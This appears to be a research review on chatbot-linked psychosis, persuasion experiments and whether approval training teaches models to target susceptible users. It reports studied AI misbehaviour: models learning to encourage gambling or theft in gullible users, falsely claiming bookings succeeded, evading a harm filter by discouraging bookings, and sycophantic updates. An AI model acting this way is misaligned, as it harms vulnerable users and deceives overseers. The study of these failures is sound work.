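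In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues at Vanderbilt (2026) searched for AI-related keywords in the notes on 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and discarded incidental matches by hand. Of the 73 patients who remained, 28 had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to worsen their psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for harmless purposes such as finding recipes.

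Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had already spent time in a psychiatric hospital. So although 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI and 18% of the harmless users, this doesn't show that chatbots are making healthy people psychotic. The researchers judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in 3 cases and amplified existing symptoms in 18. In 6 more, AI had become the subject of the delusion, and one case fitted no category.

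The high share of first episodes could also come from how doctors take notes. A doctor who meets a psychotic patient for the first time takes a full history and asks what has changed lately, so a new chatbot habit is likely to come up. A patient with twenty years of schizophrenia has a much longer record, which is more likely to include an incidental mention of ChatGPT, such as using it for recipes. Both patterns would widen the difference between the groups even if chatbots had no effect.

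The illness may also come before the heavy use. Julia Sheffield, who co-wrote the study, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If they take those questions to a chatbot, their heavy use is partly a symptom of the psychosis. The chatbot could still worsen the illness, but a study that finds heavy use before diagnosis will overstate the chatbot's effect.

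Bergson and colleagues' overall rate of 0.013% does not "converge" with OpenAI's figures, as they write it does, because the two measure different things. Their rate is the share of mental health patients whose notes mentioned a harmful interaction at any time in more than three years, while OpenAI's figures cover all users in a single week. The timing of the cases also calls for caution. Doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, was released in May 2024, but over the same two years many more people started using chatbots and more doctors thought to ask about them.

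Aarhus University's *New research* describes how a Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings. The terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients. In 38 of them, chatbot use seemed to have caused harm, most often by worsening delusions (11 patients). Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that might have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg" because nobody asked patients about chatbots systematically, and he is probably right that many patients with harmful use went unrecorded. But some of the 38 would have got worse anyway, so the figure could undercount worrying chatbot use and still overcount the cases that would not have happened without chatbots.

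The largest collection of individual accounts comes from a support group, the Human Line Project, which invited people to report harm through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted between August 2025 and February 2026, 95 from the affected people and 90 mostly from relatives and partners. Everyone in the sample already believed that a chatbot had done harm, so the number of reports can't show how common such harm is. Clinicians who read the reports found delusions in 102 (55%), and the chatbot had validated the beliefs in about half of those. Four of the 185 reports described a suicide.

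Earlier psychiatric diagnoses appear in 32% of all the reports, but the form for relatives had no question about diagnoses, so this figure does not show that most of these people had been well before. Among people who reported their own case, 55% had an earlier diagnosis, though only 8% had a psychotic disorder. The raters suspected a first mental illness in 45% of all reports, but their agreement on that question was poor (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

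In most reports that gave a start date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April 2025 OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. But the reporting form opened that August, and people tend to report recent experiences, so a form opened a year later might well have shown a peak in 2026.

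### Two replies to the base-rate objection

Making an existing illness worse is also a form of influence, as people who worry about chatbots often point out, and the definition of excess cases includes it. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) notes that psychiatry already recognizes factors that set off an episode (precipitating) and factors that keep it going (perpetuating). Alexander suggests how a small influence might have a large effect. Flattery would merely please most people, but in somebody prone to mania, a flattering delusion causes excitement, excitement prevents sleep, and lack of sleep makes the delusion worse.

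A chatbot's effect on psychosis is hard to measure because psychotic illnesses get better and worse without one, and patients come to hospital when they are at their worst. A doctor who sees a bad relapse and a transcript full of validation will naturally connect the two. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) reviewed excerpts from the conversations of a man in his thirties, in which the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They still judged the chatbot one of several factors and not the main cause, since drugs had set off the episode. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, by López González, describes a young woman who had lost her brother three years earlier and hoped that a chatbot could digitally resurrect him. She had been sleeping badly,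 and the chatbot reassured her that she wasn't crazy. Because her grief, her sleeplessness and the chatbot's validation occurred together, her history alone cannot show how much each contributed.

An assessor who counts worsening as a chatbot's influence must also count improvement, and so should include both the 32 Danish patients who used chatbots constructively and the 38 whom chatbots seemed to harm. If chatbots prevent some relapses and cause others, the net number of excess cases may be small even though some people suffer badly. The assessor should report both numbers, not just the difference, because the claim about a susceptible few concerns the people harmed.

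A different reply is that a chatbot's validation can delay recovery. This would add no new patients, so a study of incidence would miss it. It would show up in prevalence, because the number of people ill at any time is the number who fall ill each week multiplied by how many weeks they stay ill. Suppose that OpenAI's 560,000 are all real cases and that chatbots lengthen the average episode from eight weeks to ten. Then 112,000 of the people ill in any given week would have recovered by now without the chatbot.

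The evidence that chatbots delay recovery is thin. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in his first psychotic episode who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks on an antipsychotic he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have been counteracting the drug, or he may have been skipping doses or had an illness that responds slowly, and spent his evenings with the chatbot because he was still unwell. In the Human Line Project's reports that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months, but there is no comparable group of people who did not use chatbots.

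Both replies show that base rates don't prove chatbots harmless, but neither provides an estimate of the excess. For now, it could be anywhere from close to zero to a substantial part of the crises that OpenAI detects.

### Studies that could measure the effect

The obvious study would follow a large group of people over time, record their chatbot use and health, and compare users with similar non-users. But with 25 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, researchers would need roughly 100,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk within a year. To detect a 10% increase, they would need more than six million in each. Developers have that many users and their conversations, but health services hold the medical records. Linking the two, with patients' consent, would make such a study possible.

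Some people turn to chatbots because they are already becoming ill, so even a large study needs to establish what happened first. Researchers can use dated chat logs to check whether a delusion appears in the user's messages before the chatbot encourages it, and whether sleepless nights came before or after the long conversations. López González reports that psychiatrists in San Francisco have begun to study patients' logs. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues for following people over time because a minority of users seem to drift into delusion or crisis over days or weeks, and disrupted sleep and withdrawal from others may come first. Repeated short questionnaires could detect those changes in people who never see a doctor.

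Randomisation would give the clearest answer. A developer could randomly assign millions of users to either its current model or one that challenges delusional beliefs more firmly, then compare hospital admissions among users who agreed to share their records. Because chance decided who got which model, any difference would come from the models. The trial would measure how much harm the current model's extra validation does, but not how users would fare without any chatbot. Developers could also introduce features such as memory to randomly chosen users at different times. This would avoid the problem of April 2025, when a sycophantic update and a new memory feature arrived in the same month, making their effects hard to separate.

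The claim about delayed recovery would be much easier to test, because recovery is common. Clinics could give the usual treatment to all first-episode patients who use chatbots heavily, and offer half of them help in cutting down. If half of the patients normally recover within twelve weeks, a trial with about 390 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting an improvement to 60%. Alexander draws a comparison with *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person absorbs another's delusion and usually recovers once the two are apart. If chatbots work in a similar way, cutting down should help people who picked up their delusion from a chatbot much more than people who were psychotic before they started using one.

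## Reading average effects without missing the few

Randomised trials of chatbots and mental illness are still mostly proposals, but researchers have already run very large randomised experiments on persuasion. Randomisation keeps users' pre-existing differences from biasing the results, but these experiments usually report an average effect, which can hide large effects on a few people.

### What the large experiments found

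*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the biggest experiments, which tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. Compared with a control group, a model given no information about the participant moved opinion by about 8.5 points. Personalisation added only 0.43 points, even though some models were given participants' reasons for their views and details such as age and party. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

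*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed. In a separate test, participants could donate from a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI's effect on opinion faded, however, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later.

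Participants in both studies knew they were discussing a political issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence instead. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinion on a yes-or-no question had moved by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

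Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good argument about the average voter, but it is less reassuring about the people in the clinical reports, many of whom chose to return to the same conversation night after night.

### How an average hides a minority

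In the earlier example, where 0.1% of people move 50 points and nobody else moves, the average effect is only 0.05 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many people in each group:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the mean. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found a standard deviation of about 22 points for changes in belief after a chatbot conversation. With that value and an average effect of 0.05 points, each group needs about 3 million people.

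Typical studies are ten thousand times smaller. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested whether personalised AI scenarios make distant policy risks feel close, aimed for 300 people per group. A group that size is enough to detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, or about 5 points on Shen and colleagues' scale. If one person in a thousand is susceptible, a group of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them.

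A large average effect doesn't show how the effect is distributed. An effect of 8.5 points could mean that everybody moved 8.5 points, or that 17% moved 50 points and the rest stayed where they were. The same is true of small effects. Eight weeks of covert argument had an average effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which is about 0.75 points if the standard deviation is 22. That average could result from 1.5% of participants moving 50 points and the rest not moving. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average doesn't rule it out.

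At least one study has found similar average effects with different extremes. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory in conversations with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Arguing for the theory substantially raised average belief, and arguing against it substantially lowered average belief, with no consistent advantage for either direction. However, arguing against the theory produced more large changes of mind than arguing for it.

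Researchers could report such extremes routinely. *Just the Facts* (2026), another study of conversations about conspiracy theories, measured every participant's belief before and after the conversation, including in a control group that talked with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters. Researchers can use such data to calculate what share of each group moved at least 50 points, which would be the most useful figure for assessing the claim about the few.

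Susceptible people may also be missing from the sample. Trials of mental health treatments commonly exclude people with active psychosis or suicidal intent, for good ethical reasons. Persuasion studies screen less directly. *The As-If Machine* admitted only people who had completed at least 100 earlier online tasks with a 98% approval rating, and its first experiment warned them about serious medical content. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues excluded participants who failed a check of their engagement with the task. Shen and colleagues kept self-harm and other high-stakes topics out of their conversations, so they acknowledge that they may have underestimated manipulation. If filters like these remove nine in ten susceptible people, the average effect in the earlier example drops to 0.005 points, and each group would need 300 million people.

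### Ways to look for uneven effects

An experiment cannot measure a conversation's effect on each participant, because nobody can observe how the same person would have turned out both with and without it. But it can show whether some kinds of people are affected more than others, or whether outcomes vary more in the treated group than in the control group.

The simplest method is subgroup analysis, which estimates the effect separately for, say, younger and older participants. It works extremely well if researchers know which trait to look for. With a perfect test for susceptibility, a handful of susceptible people in each group would reveal a 50-point effect. Even a crude marker helps a great deal. The table shows how many people each approach needs if 0.1% of the population moves 50 points:

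| What researchers compare | People needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| Average change among everyone | 3 million |
| Variance of the changes | 1.2 million |
| Average change among the 5% of people with a marker that every susceptible person has | 7,600 |
| Share showing an outcome that every susceptible person shows, but only 1 in 10,000 others | 9,400 |

Using the marker requires screening about 304,000 people to find enough who have it, but that is only about a twentieth of the 6 million needed to compare averages among everyone. Based on the last row, a less demanding approach may be to choose an outcome that hardly ever occurs without the influence. For example, many people change their answer on a 100-point scale for no particular reason, but very few stop taking a prescribed medicine because a chatbot told them it was poison.

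Published subgroup analyses mostly use broad categories. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues divided their participants in 14 ways, giving 49 overlapping subgroups, and AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points across them. This comparison measures only the gap between AI and human persuaders, so a group that is unusually easy for both to persuade would not stand out.

Estimates for small subgroups are also imprecise. In one experiment from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), talking to an AI about a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelics raised support by 14.8 points among strong opponents and lowered it by 5.6 points among strong supporters. The effects differ in size by 9.2 points, but because there were only 99 strong opponents and 209 strong supporters, the 95% confidence interval for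 that difference runs from about 0 to 19 points.

When researchers don't know which trait matters, they can use a causal forest, an algorithm that builds many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits participants by their traits so that the treatment's effect differs as much as possible between the two resulting groups. Averaging over the trees predicts the effect for a person with any given combination of traits. To guard against chance patterns, researchers can build the trees on one part of the data and estimate the effects on another, as Lin and colleagues did. In Canada, the most important trait was trust in AI, and people who trusted it more moved further. In Poland it was age, and older people moved less.

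The finding about trust fits the worry that some users defer to chatbots too readily. But Lin and colleagues label these analyses exploratory, and a causal forest will rank some trait first even if everyone responds alike. The Canadian forest was also unlikely to detect a very small minority. It used data from 766 people, and if 0.1% of people were susceptible, a sample that size would include fewer than one of them on average. Its 19 traits included income, belief in God and warmth toward the Liberal Party, but not loneliness, poor sleep or a history of mental illness.

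A comparison of variances needs no list of traits. If a conversation moves everyone by the same amount, the treated group's scores shift but are no more spread out than the control group's. If it moves people by different amounts, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) usually changes:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_1) = \mathrm{Var}(Y_0) + \mathrm{Var}(\tau) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_0, \tau)$$

In this formula, $Y_0$ is a person's score without the conversation, $Y_1$ is their score with it, and $\tau$ is the difference. If 0.1% of people move 50 points, and they are otherwise typical, the conversation adds about 2.5 to a variance of 484. The standard deviation rises only from 22 to 22.06, which is why the table gives such a large number for this method. Equal variances also don't prove equal effects, because if the people who move furthest upward started out lowest, the last term is negative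 and can cancel the one before it.

### When large changes are only noise

A quicker approach would be to measure how much each participant changed and call those who changed most the susceptible minority. Shen and colleagues' data seem suited to this. They had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on AI. Beliefs rose by 3.3 points on average and the median change was near zero, but the standard deviation was about 22. If the changes followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with that mean and standard deviation, about 17 participants' beliefs would have risen by more than 50 points.

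Much of that spread could be random error. If people's answers vary by chance with a standard deviation of 15.6 points each time they move the slider, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 22 even if nobody changes their mind. The study's design also adds to the spread, because some chatbots had harmful incentives and others had prosocial ones that pushed the opposite way. A rough check is to count the large changes in the unexpected direction, since random error produces those too.

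Only part of the spread is error, though. GPT-4o predicted each participant's second rating from the transcript and the first rating. Its predicted changes had a correlation of 0.46 with the real ones, so they account for about a fifth of the variance. But part of that success may come from the first rating alone. Somebody who starts at 98 has little room to go up, and extreme first answers tend to be followed by less extreme ones (regression to the mean). Giving GPT-4o the participant's demographic details and personality scores did not improve its predictions, so a standard questionnaire may not be much help in identifying susceptible people.

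Regression to the mean can also make a group look susceptible when it isn't. In Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment, some supporters of the candidate Rafał Trzaskowski talked to an AI that also favoured him. Those who had put their chance of voting below 100% raised it by 8.3 points on average, while those who had started at 100% lowered it very slightly. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to regression to the mean, since someone at 100% can only go down. Some of the 8.3-point rise may also be regression to the mean, so these results aren't enough to conclude that hesitant voters are highly persuadable and committed ones immune. To find out how much of the rise is regression, an analyst has to compare hesitant voters who had this conversation with hesitant voters who had a different one.

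The best way to separate lasting susceptibility from noise is to test the same people more than once. Someone who moves 50 points in one conversation by chance will probably move an ordinary amount in the next, whereas a susceptible person will tend to move a long way again. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues already have suitable data, because participants in their three opinion studies had about four conversations each. They used a statistical model in which each participant has a different baseline but a given type of persuader has the same effect on everyone. The data are public, so other researchers could fit a model in which the effect also varies from person to person. With about 4,000 participants, they would probably miss a susceptible minority of one in a thousand but could detect one of several per cent.

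### The evidence that people respond alike

The political scientist Alexander Coppock has produced the best evidence against a large susceptible minority, at least in politics. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock uses many survey experiments to argue that political information moves different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts, even when they start far apart. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck also ran the 59 advertising experiments that sceptics of hyper-persuasion cite. The results fit this pattern, with small effects regardless of which party viewers supported or who paid for the advertisement. This evidence seriously weakens the assumption that a small average effect must hide large effects on some people.

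Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four types of persuasive AI. All four changed attitudes, but tailoring the message or letting people interact with the AI did not work much better than a single generic message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found little benefit from personalisation. If different people needed very different arguments, tailoring should have helped more. But these results are only about which arguments work on whom. Someone who believes whatever a chatbot tells them would be persuaded just as easily by a generic message, so having such people in a study would not make tailoring look more effective.

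Coppock's evidence also compares averages across large groups, which can be similar even if one group contains a tiny minority who are easy to manipulate. If 0.2% of one party's supporters move 50 points and none of the other party's do, the averages differ by 0.1 points. No advertising experiment could detect a difference that small. So the evidence counts heavily against the idea that, say, a quarter of the electorate is easy to manipulate, but hardly at all against the idea that one person in a thousand is.

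It is doubtful whether the finding extends to long, personal conversations. Everyone who watches an advertisement sees the same thing, whereas a chatbot's next message depends on the user's last one. If a woman mentions that her phone has been behaving oddly and the chatbot treats this as suspicious, she may return with more evidence and get a reply that supports her suspicion more strongly. Two people who differ only slightly at the start could end up with very different beliefs. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than written messages on average, but nine-minute conversations are too short to show whether people's beliefs diverge over months.

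Large differences could also arise among people who respond identically to each conversation. Suppose every conversation has the same effect, the effects add up, and each fades steadily to 40% of its original size within a month. For someone who has one such conversation a month, the total effect levels off at 1.7 times that of a single conversation. For someone who has one every day, it levels off at 33 times. The daily user would be at risk because of heavy use rather than an unusual mind, so limits on use might help more than screening for vulnerability. Real effects presumably stop adding up well before that point, and Velez and colleagues' result is evidence against rapid accumulation. However, their participants encountered the argument only when economics came up, which may not have been often.

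Harm also depends on what people do, and their opinions are an imperfect guide to that. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. Groups whose opinions shift by similar amounts may therefore change their behaviour by different amounts.

The combined evidence makes it unlikely that more than a few per cent of users are especially susceptible to ordinary political persuasion. But there is almost no experimental evidence on how months of intimate conversation affect someone who is already unwell.

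### Why a small average can still matter

Even if everyone responds alike, a small average effect can do a lot of damage. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this argument about disease in the 1985 paper *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, which explains that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Rose gave the example of Down's syndrome, where the risk for each pregnancy is much higher in mothers over 40, but women under 30 had so many more babies that they accounted for about half of all cases.

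Rose also saw that the number of people at an extreme depends on the population's average. In 1990, Rose and Simon Day compared 52 populations in 32 countries and found that a population's average blood pressure closely predicted how many of its members had high blood pressure. The same was true of body weight and alcohol intake.

The same arithmetic applies to beliefs. If the strength of a harmful belief follows a normal distribution, and people act on it only when they are more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, then 0.135% of people would act on it, or 1.08 million out of 800 million users. If chatbots move everybody up by 0.1 standard deviations, the share above the threshold rises to 0.187%, or 1.49 million. A shift too small for most users to notice would add over 400,000 people, an increase of 38%. An experiment with about 1,600 people per group would have a good chance of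 detecting that shift, so averages are the right measure for this kind of harm. Even a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, the size of the covert effect that Velez and colleagues found, would add about 127,000 people.

These figures depend on the shape of the distribution far from the mean, where data are scarcest. In a Laplace distribution, which has more people at the extremes, the same shift of 0.1 standard deviations raises the number above the threshold by only 15%. But far more people were already above it, so the shift adds about 870,000 people.

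All of the additional people were already just below the threshold, and the chatbot moved their beliefs no further than anyone else's. Still, a psychiatrist who met them would find that they had held unusual beliefs for years, and might reasonably conclude that chatbots harm only the vulnerable. Clinical cases alone therefore can't show whether a chatbot affects a few people strongly or everyone slightly, because vulnerable patients would come to the clinic in either case.

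Rose distinguished two approaches to prevention. A high-risk strategy is to find and treat the people most likely to fall ill. It offers each of them a large benefit and leaves everyone else alone, but it requires accurate screening and does nothing about the cause. A population strategy is to lower the average risk, for example by getting a whole country to eat less salt. Rose saw a place for both, but thought removing the causes of new cases should take priority.

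For a chatbot, a high-risk strategy would mean recognising users in crisis and answering them differently, while a population strategy would mean making the model less sycophantic with everyone. In the normal-distribution example, suppose a company finds half of the 1.49 million people above the threshold and helps half of those it finds. It would help about 373,000 people, fewer than the 413,000 it would spare by undoing the 0.1 shift. If the harm instead falls on 0.1% of users who each move 50 points, a high-risk strategy looks much better, provided the company can identify them. A less sycophantic model would also help these users, even if the company couldn't identify them.

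Rose called the difficulty with a population strategy the prevention paradox. A measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person in it. Most people who cut down on salt would never have had a stroke. Likewise, most users of a less flattering chatbot would never have become delusional, and they may find it less pleasant to talk to. A company that judges its models by user approval therefore has a reason not to make them less flattering, even if doing so would prevent more harm than any crisis classifier.

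## Checking whether a model singles out susceptible users

Training on user approval could teach a chatbot to flatter everyone, and making it less flattering with everyone is a good remedy for that. It could instead teach the model to give most people sound answers and give harmful ones only to people who welcome them. A company that looked only at averages would then see satisfied users and very few bad answers. To check for this learned targeting, an assessor needs to know how it could arise and how it differs from ordinary bad answers to vulnerable people.

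### How approval can teach a model to target people

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, describe an experiment in which a model learned to target susceptible simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. In the main test, it acted as a therapist for invented people with problems such as gambling, smoking or violent anger. Some of these users were gameable, meaning that they rewarded responses that harmed them. Before answering, the model read a short profile of the user. The gameable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others described independent people.

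Training repeated the same cycle many times:

1. The model answers a batch of new users, each with their own profile and message.
2. Another language model plays each user and rates the answer from 1 to 10. Gameable users give high ratings to answers that encourage their bad habit, and the others prefer sound advice.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
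4. A training algorithm makes answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second group less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

The model's answers varied at random, and training made the kinds of answers that received approval more common. Nobody instructed the model to manipulate anyone. If a slightly indulgent answer to a gullible gambler got a thumbs-up, the model was slightly more indulgent in the next round. Because the model received the user's profile along with the message, training could make it more indulgent toward gullible users without changing how it treated the rest.

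Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds when all users were gameable. When only 2% were gameable, the model still learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while continuing to give appropriate advice to the vast majority. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. A trained model called the plan clever and told her how to avoid getting caught.

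### When selective harm pays

The incentive behind this result is easy to calculate. Suppose a harmful reply earns +1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else, while a safe reply earns 0 from everybody. With 2% of users gameable, the average reward per user is:

| Who gets the harmful reply | From the 2% | From the 98% | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | +0.02 | −0.98 | −0.96 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
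| Only the 2% | +0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |
| 75% of the 2%, and 20% of the rest by mistake | +0.015 | −0.196 | −0.181 |

Harming everyone is a terrible policy by this measure, and harming only the gameable users is the best one available. But the gain is small, and the last row shows that mistakes can easily wipe it out. If $s$ is the share of users who are gameable, $h$ the share of them who get the harmful reply, and $f$ the share of other users who get it by mistake, the average reward is

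$$R = s\,h - (1-s)\,f$$

This is positive only if $h/f$ is greater than $(1-s)/s$. If 2% of users are susceptible, the model must be more than 49 times as likely to give the harmful reply to a susceptible user as to anyone else. If only 0.1% are, it must be more than 999 times as likely. The model therefore needs more reliable cues to identify susceptible users when they are rarer.

The error rates in the last row come from a version of the experiment in which both kinds of user opened with identical messages and no profile distinguished them, so the model had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Half of the users in that version were gameable, so the policy would earn +0.275 under the scoring above. If only 2% were gameable, the same policy would lose reward, and training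 would push the model to be more cautious or better at telling users apart.

The calculation also assumes that dissatisfied users object. If they ignore a bad reply instead, the −1 becomes 0, and harming everyone earns the same +0.02 as harming the 2% alone. Training then gives the model no reason to be selective. So an assessor judging whether a product's feedback encourages targeting should find out whether the company counts disapproval as well as approval, and how much the model can learn about the user giving the feedback.

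### What benchmarks, safety data and filters missed

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Models trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. This is unsurprising, because the tests consist of quiz questions, poems and unfinished sentences, with no users who appear susceptible. But even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original, so the tests missed the problem partly because they measured different behavior. For example, a model that gives an honest opinion of a poem can still encourage someone to drink.

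The researchers then mixed safety data into the training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. It did improve the models' benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

Filtering was more successful. Before each round of training, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, screened the conversations and removed those it classified as harmful. This often reduced bad behaviour, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the model being trained still learned to give harmful answers from the borderline ones that remained.

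In another test, the chatbot had to book travel or tickets with a tool that always failed. Without a filter, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. With a filter, it stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. An assessor who checked only for the original lie would have concluded that the filter had worked.

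When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason before answering, its written reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Searching such reasoning for an admission of bad intent would therefore miss most cases.

### Does the result carry over to real users?

Williams and colleagues tested whether the 2% result depended on user profiles that hinted some users were gullible. They replaced the hint with an arbitrary trait, so that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model still learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

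In a harder version, there was no profile and the two groups wrote very similar messages. The model struggled to tell them apart after one message but could after two. However, in every check, half of the users were gameable. The checks show that a model doesn't need to be told who is gullible. They don't show that it can find a 2% minority from subtle hints, which the reward calculation suggests is much harder.

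The experiments also involved no real people, and some of the situations were artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. The models were small, although harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters when all users were gameable. The result applies less to feedback from paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score its answer and so can't tailor it to that person's weaknesses.

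Some real users may plausibly reward harmful answers, since Claude users gave a higher share of thumbs-up to conversations that could distort their beliefs. Companies also train models on real users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a Llama model to attract "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. The team combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on Love received 28% more of these reactions than the version with none, but it scored lower on the team's measures of helpfulness and safety. When the team trained too heavily on the Love reward, the model began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

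Meta's system met some of the conditions for learning to target susceptible users. The model that predicted Love reactions read up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, which might reveal that a user was lonely or credulous. Love reactions were also especially common in some kinds of conversation, including those in which people bonded with the AI. About 100,000 of the predictor's million training examples had received a Love reaction, so if susceptible users had given 2% of those, it would have learned from 2,000 of their approvals. But a reply without a reaction counted as 0 even if the user hated it, so only the separate helpfulness and safety rewards discouraged bad replies to everyone else. We can't tell from the 28% rise in the overall rate of Love reactions whether the chatbot treated some users differently.

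The closest follow-up to the Williams experiment, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), suggests that whether a model targets susceptible users depends on whether it can identify them. The paper describes training a model to satisfy a mix of simulated users, only some of whom wanted validation. When the model could identify those users, it learned to target them, as in the earlier experiment. When it couldn't, it became more likely to endorse everyone's behaviour, even that of users who explicitly asked for the opposite. It could still distinguish users who were at fault from those who weren't, but it sided with users on weaker grounds.

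A model that can't tell users apart has to use one policy for all of them, so a minority's taste for validation can change the answers everyone gets. Mild flattery loses much less reward from users who dislike it than encouraging theft does. If 30% of users reward flattery with +1 and the other 70% are only slightly annoyed, at −0.2, flattering everyone earns an average of 0.30 − 0.14 = +0.16 per user.

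### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval training failing in a real product looks more like a general drop in the model's standards across users than like targeting of susceptible ones. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

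OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, it explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, including fresher data and changes to memory, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

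OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test that could block a launch, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

The episode answers part of the objection that Williams and colleagues used only simulated users. It shows that real approval data can help make a widely used model more sycophantic, and that a company can release such a model because its users like it. But it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because the company made several changes at once.

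It is not evidence of selective targeting either. OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour and did not compare its answers to vulnerable and other users. The company recognised the problem within a weekend, which would have been much less likely if the model had flattered only one user in fifty. The model could still have targeted some users as well. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, and memory could also supply the personal details that targeting requires. But no published evidence shows that targeting occurred.

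### How chatbots respond to vulnerable people

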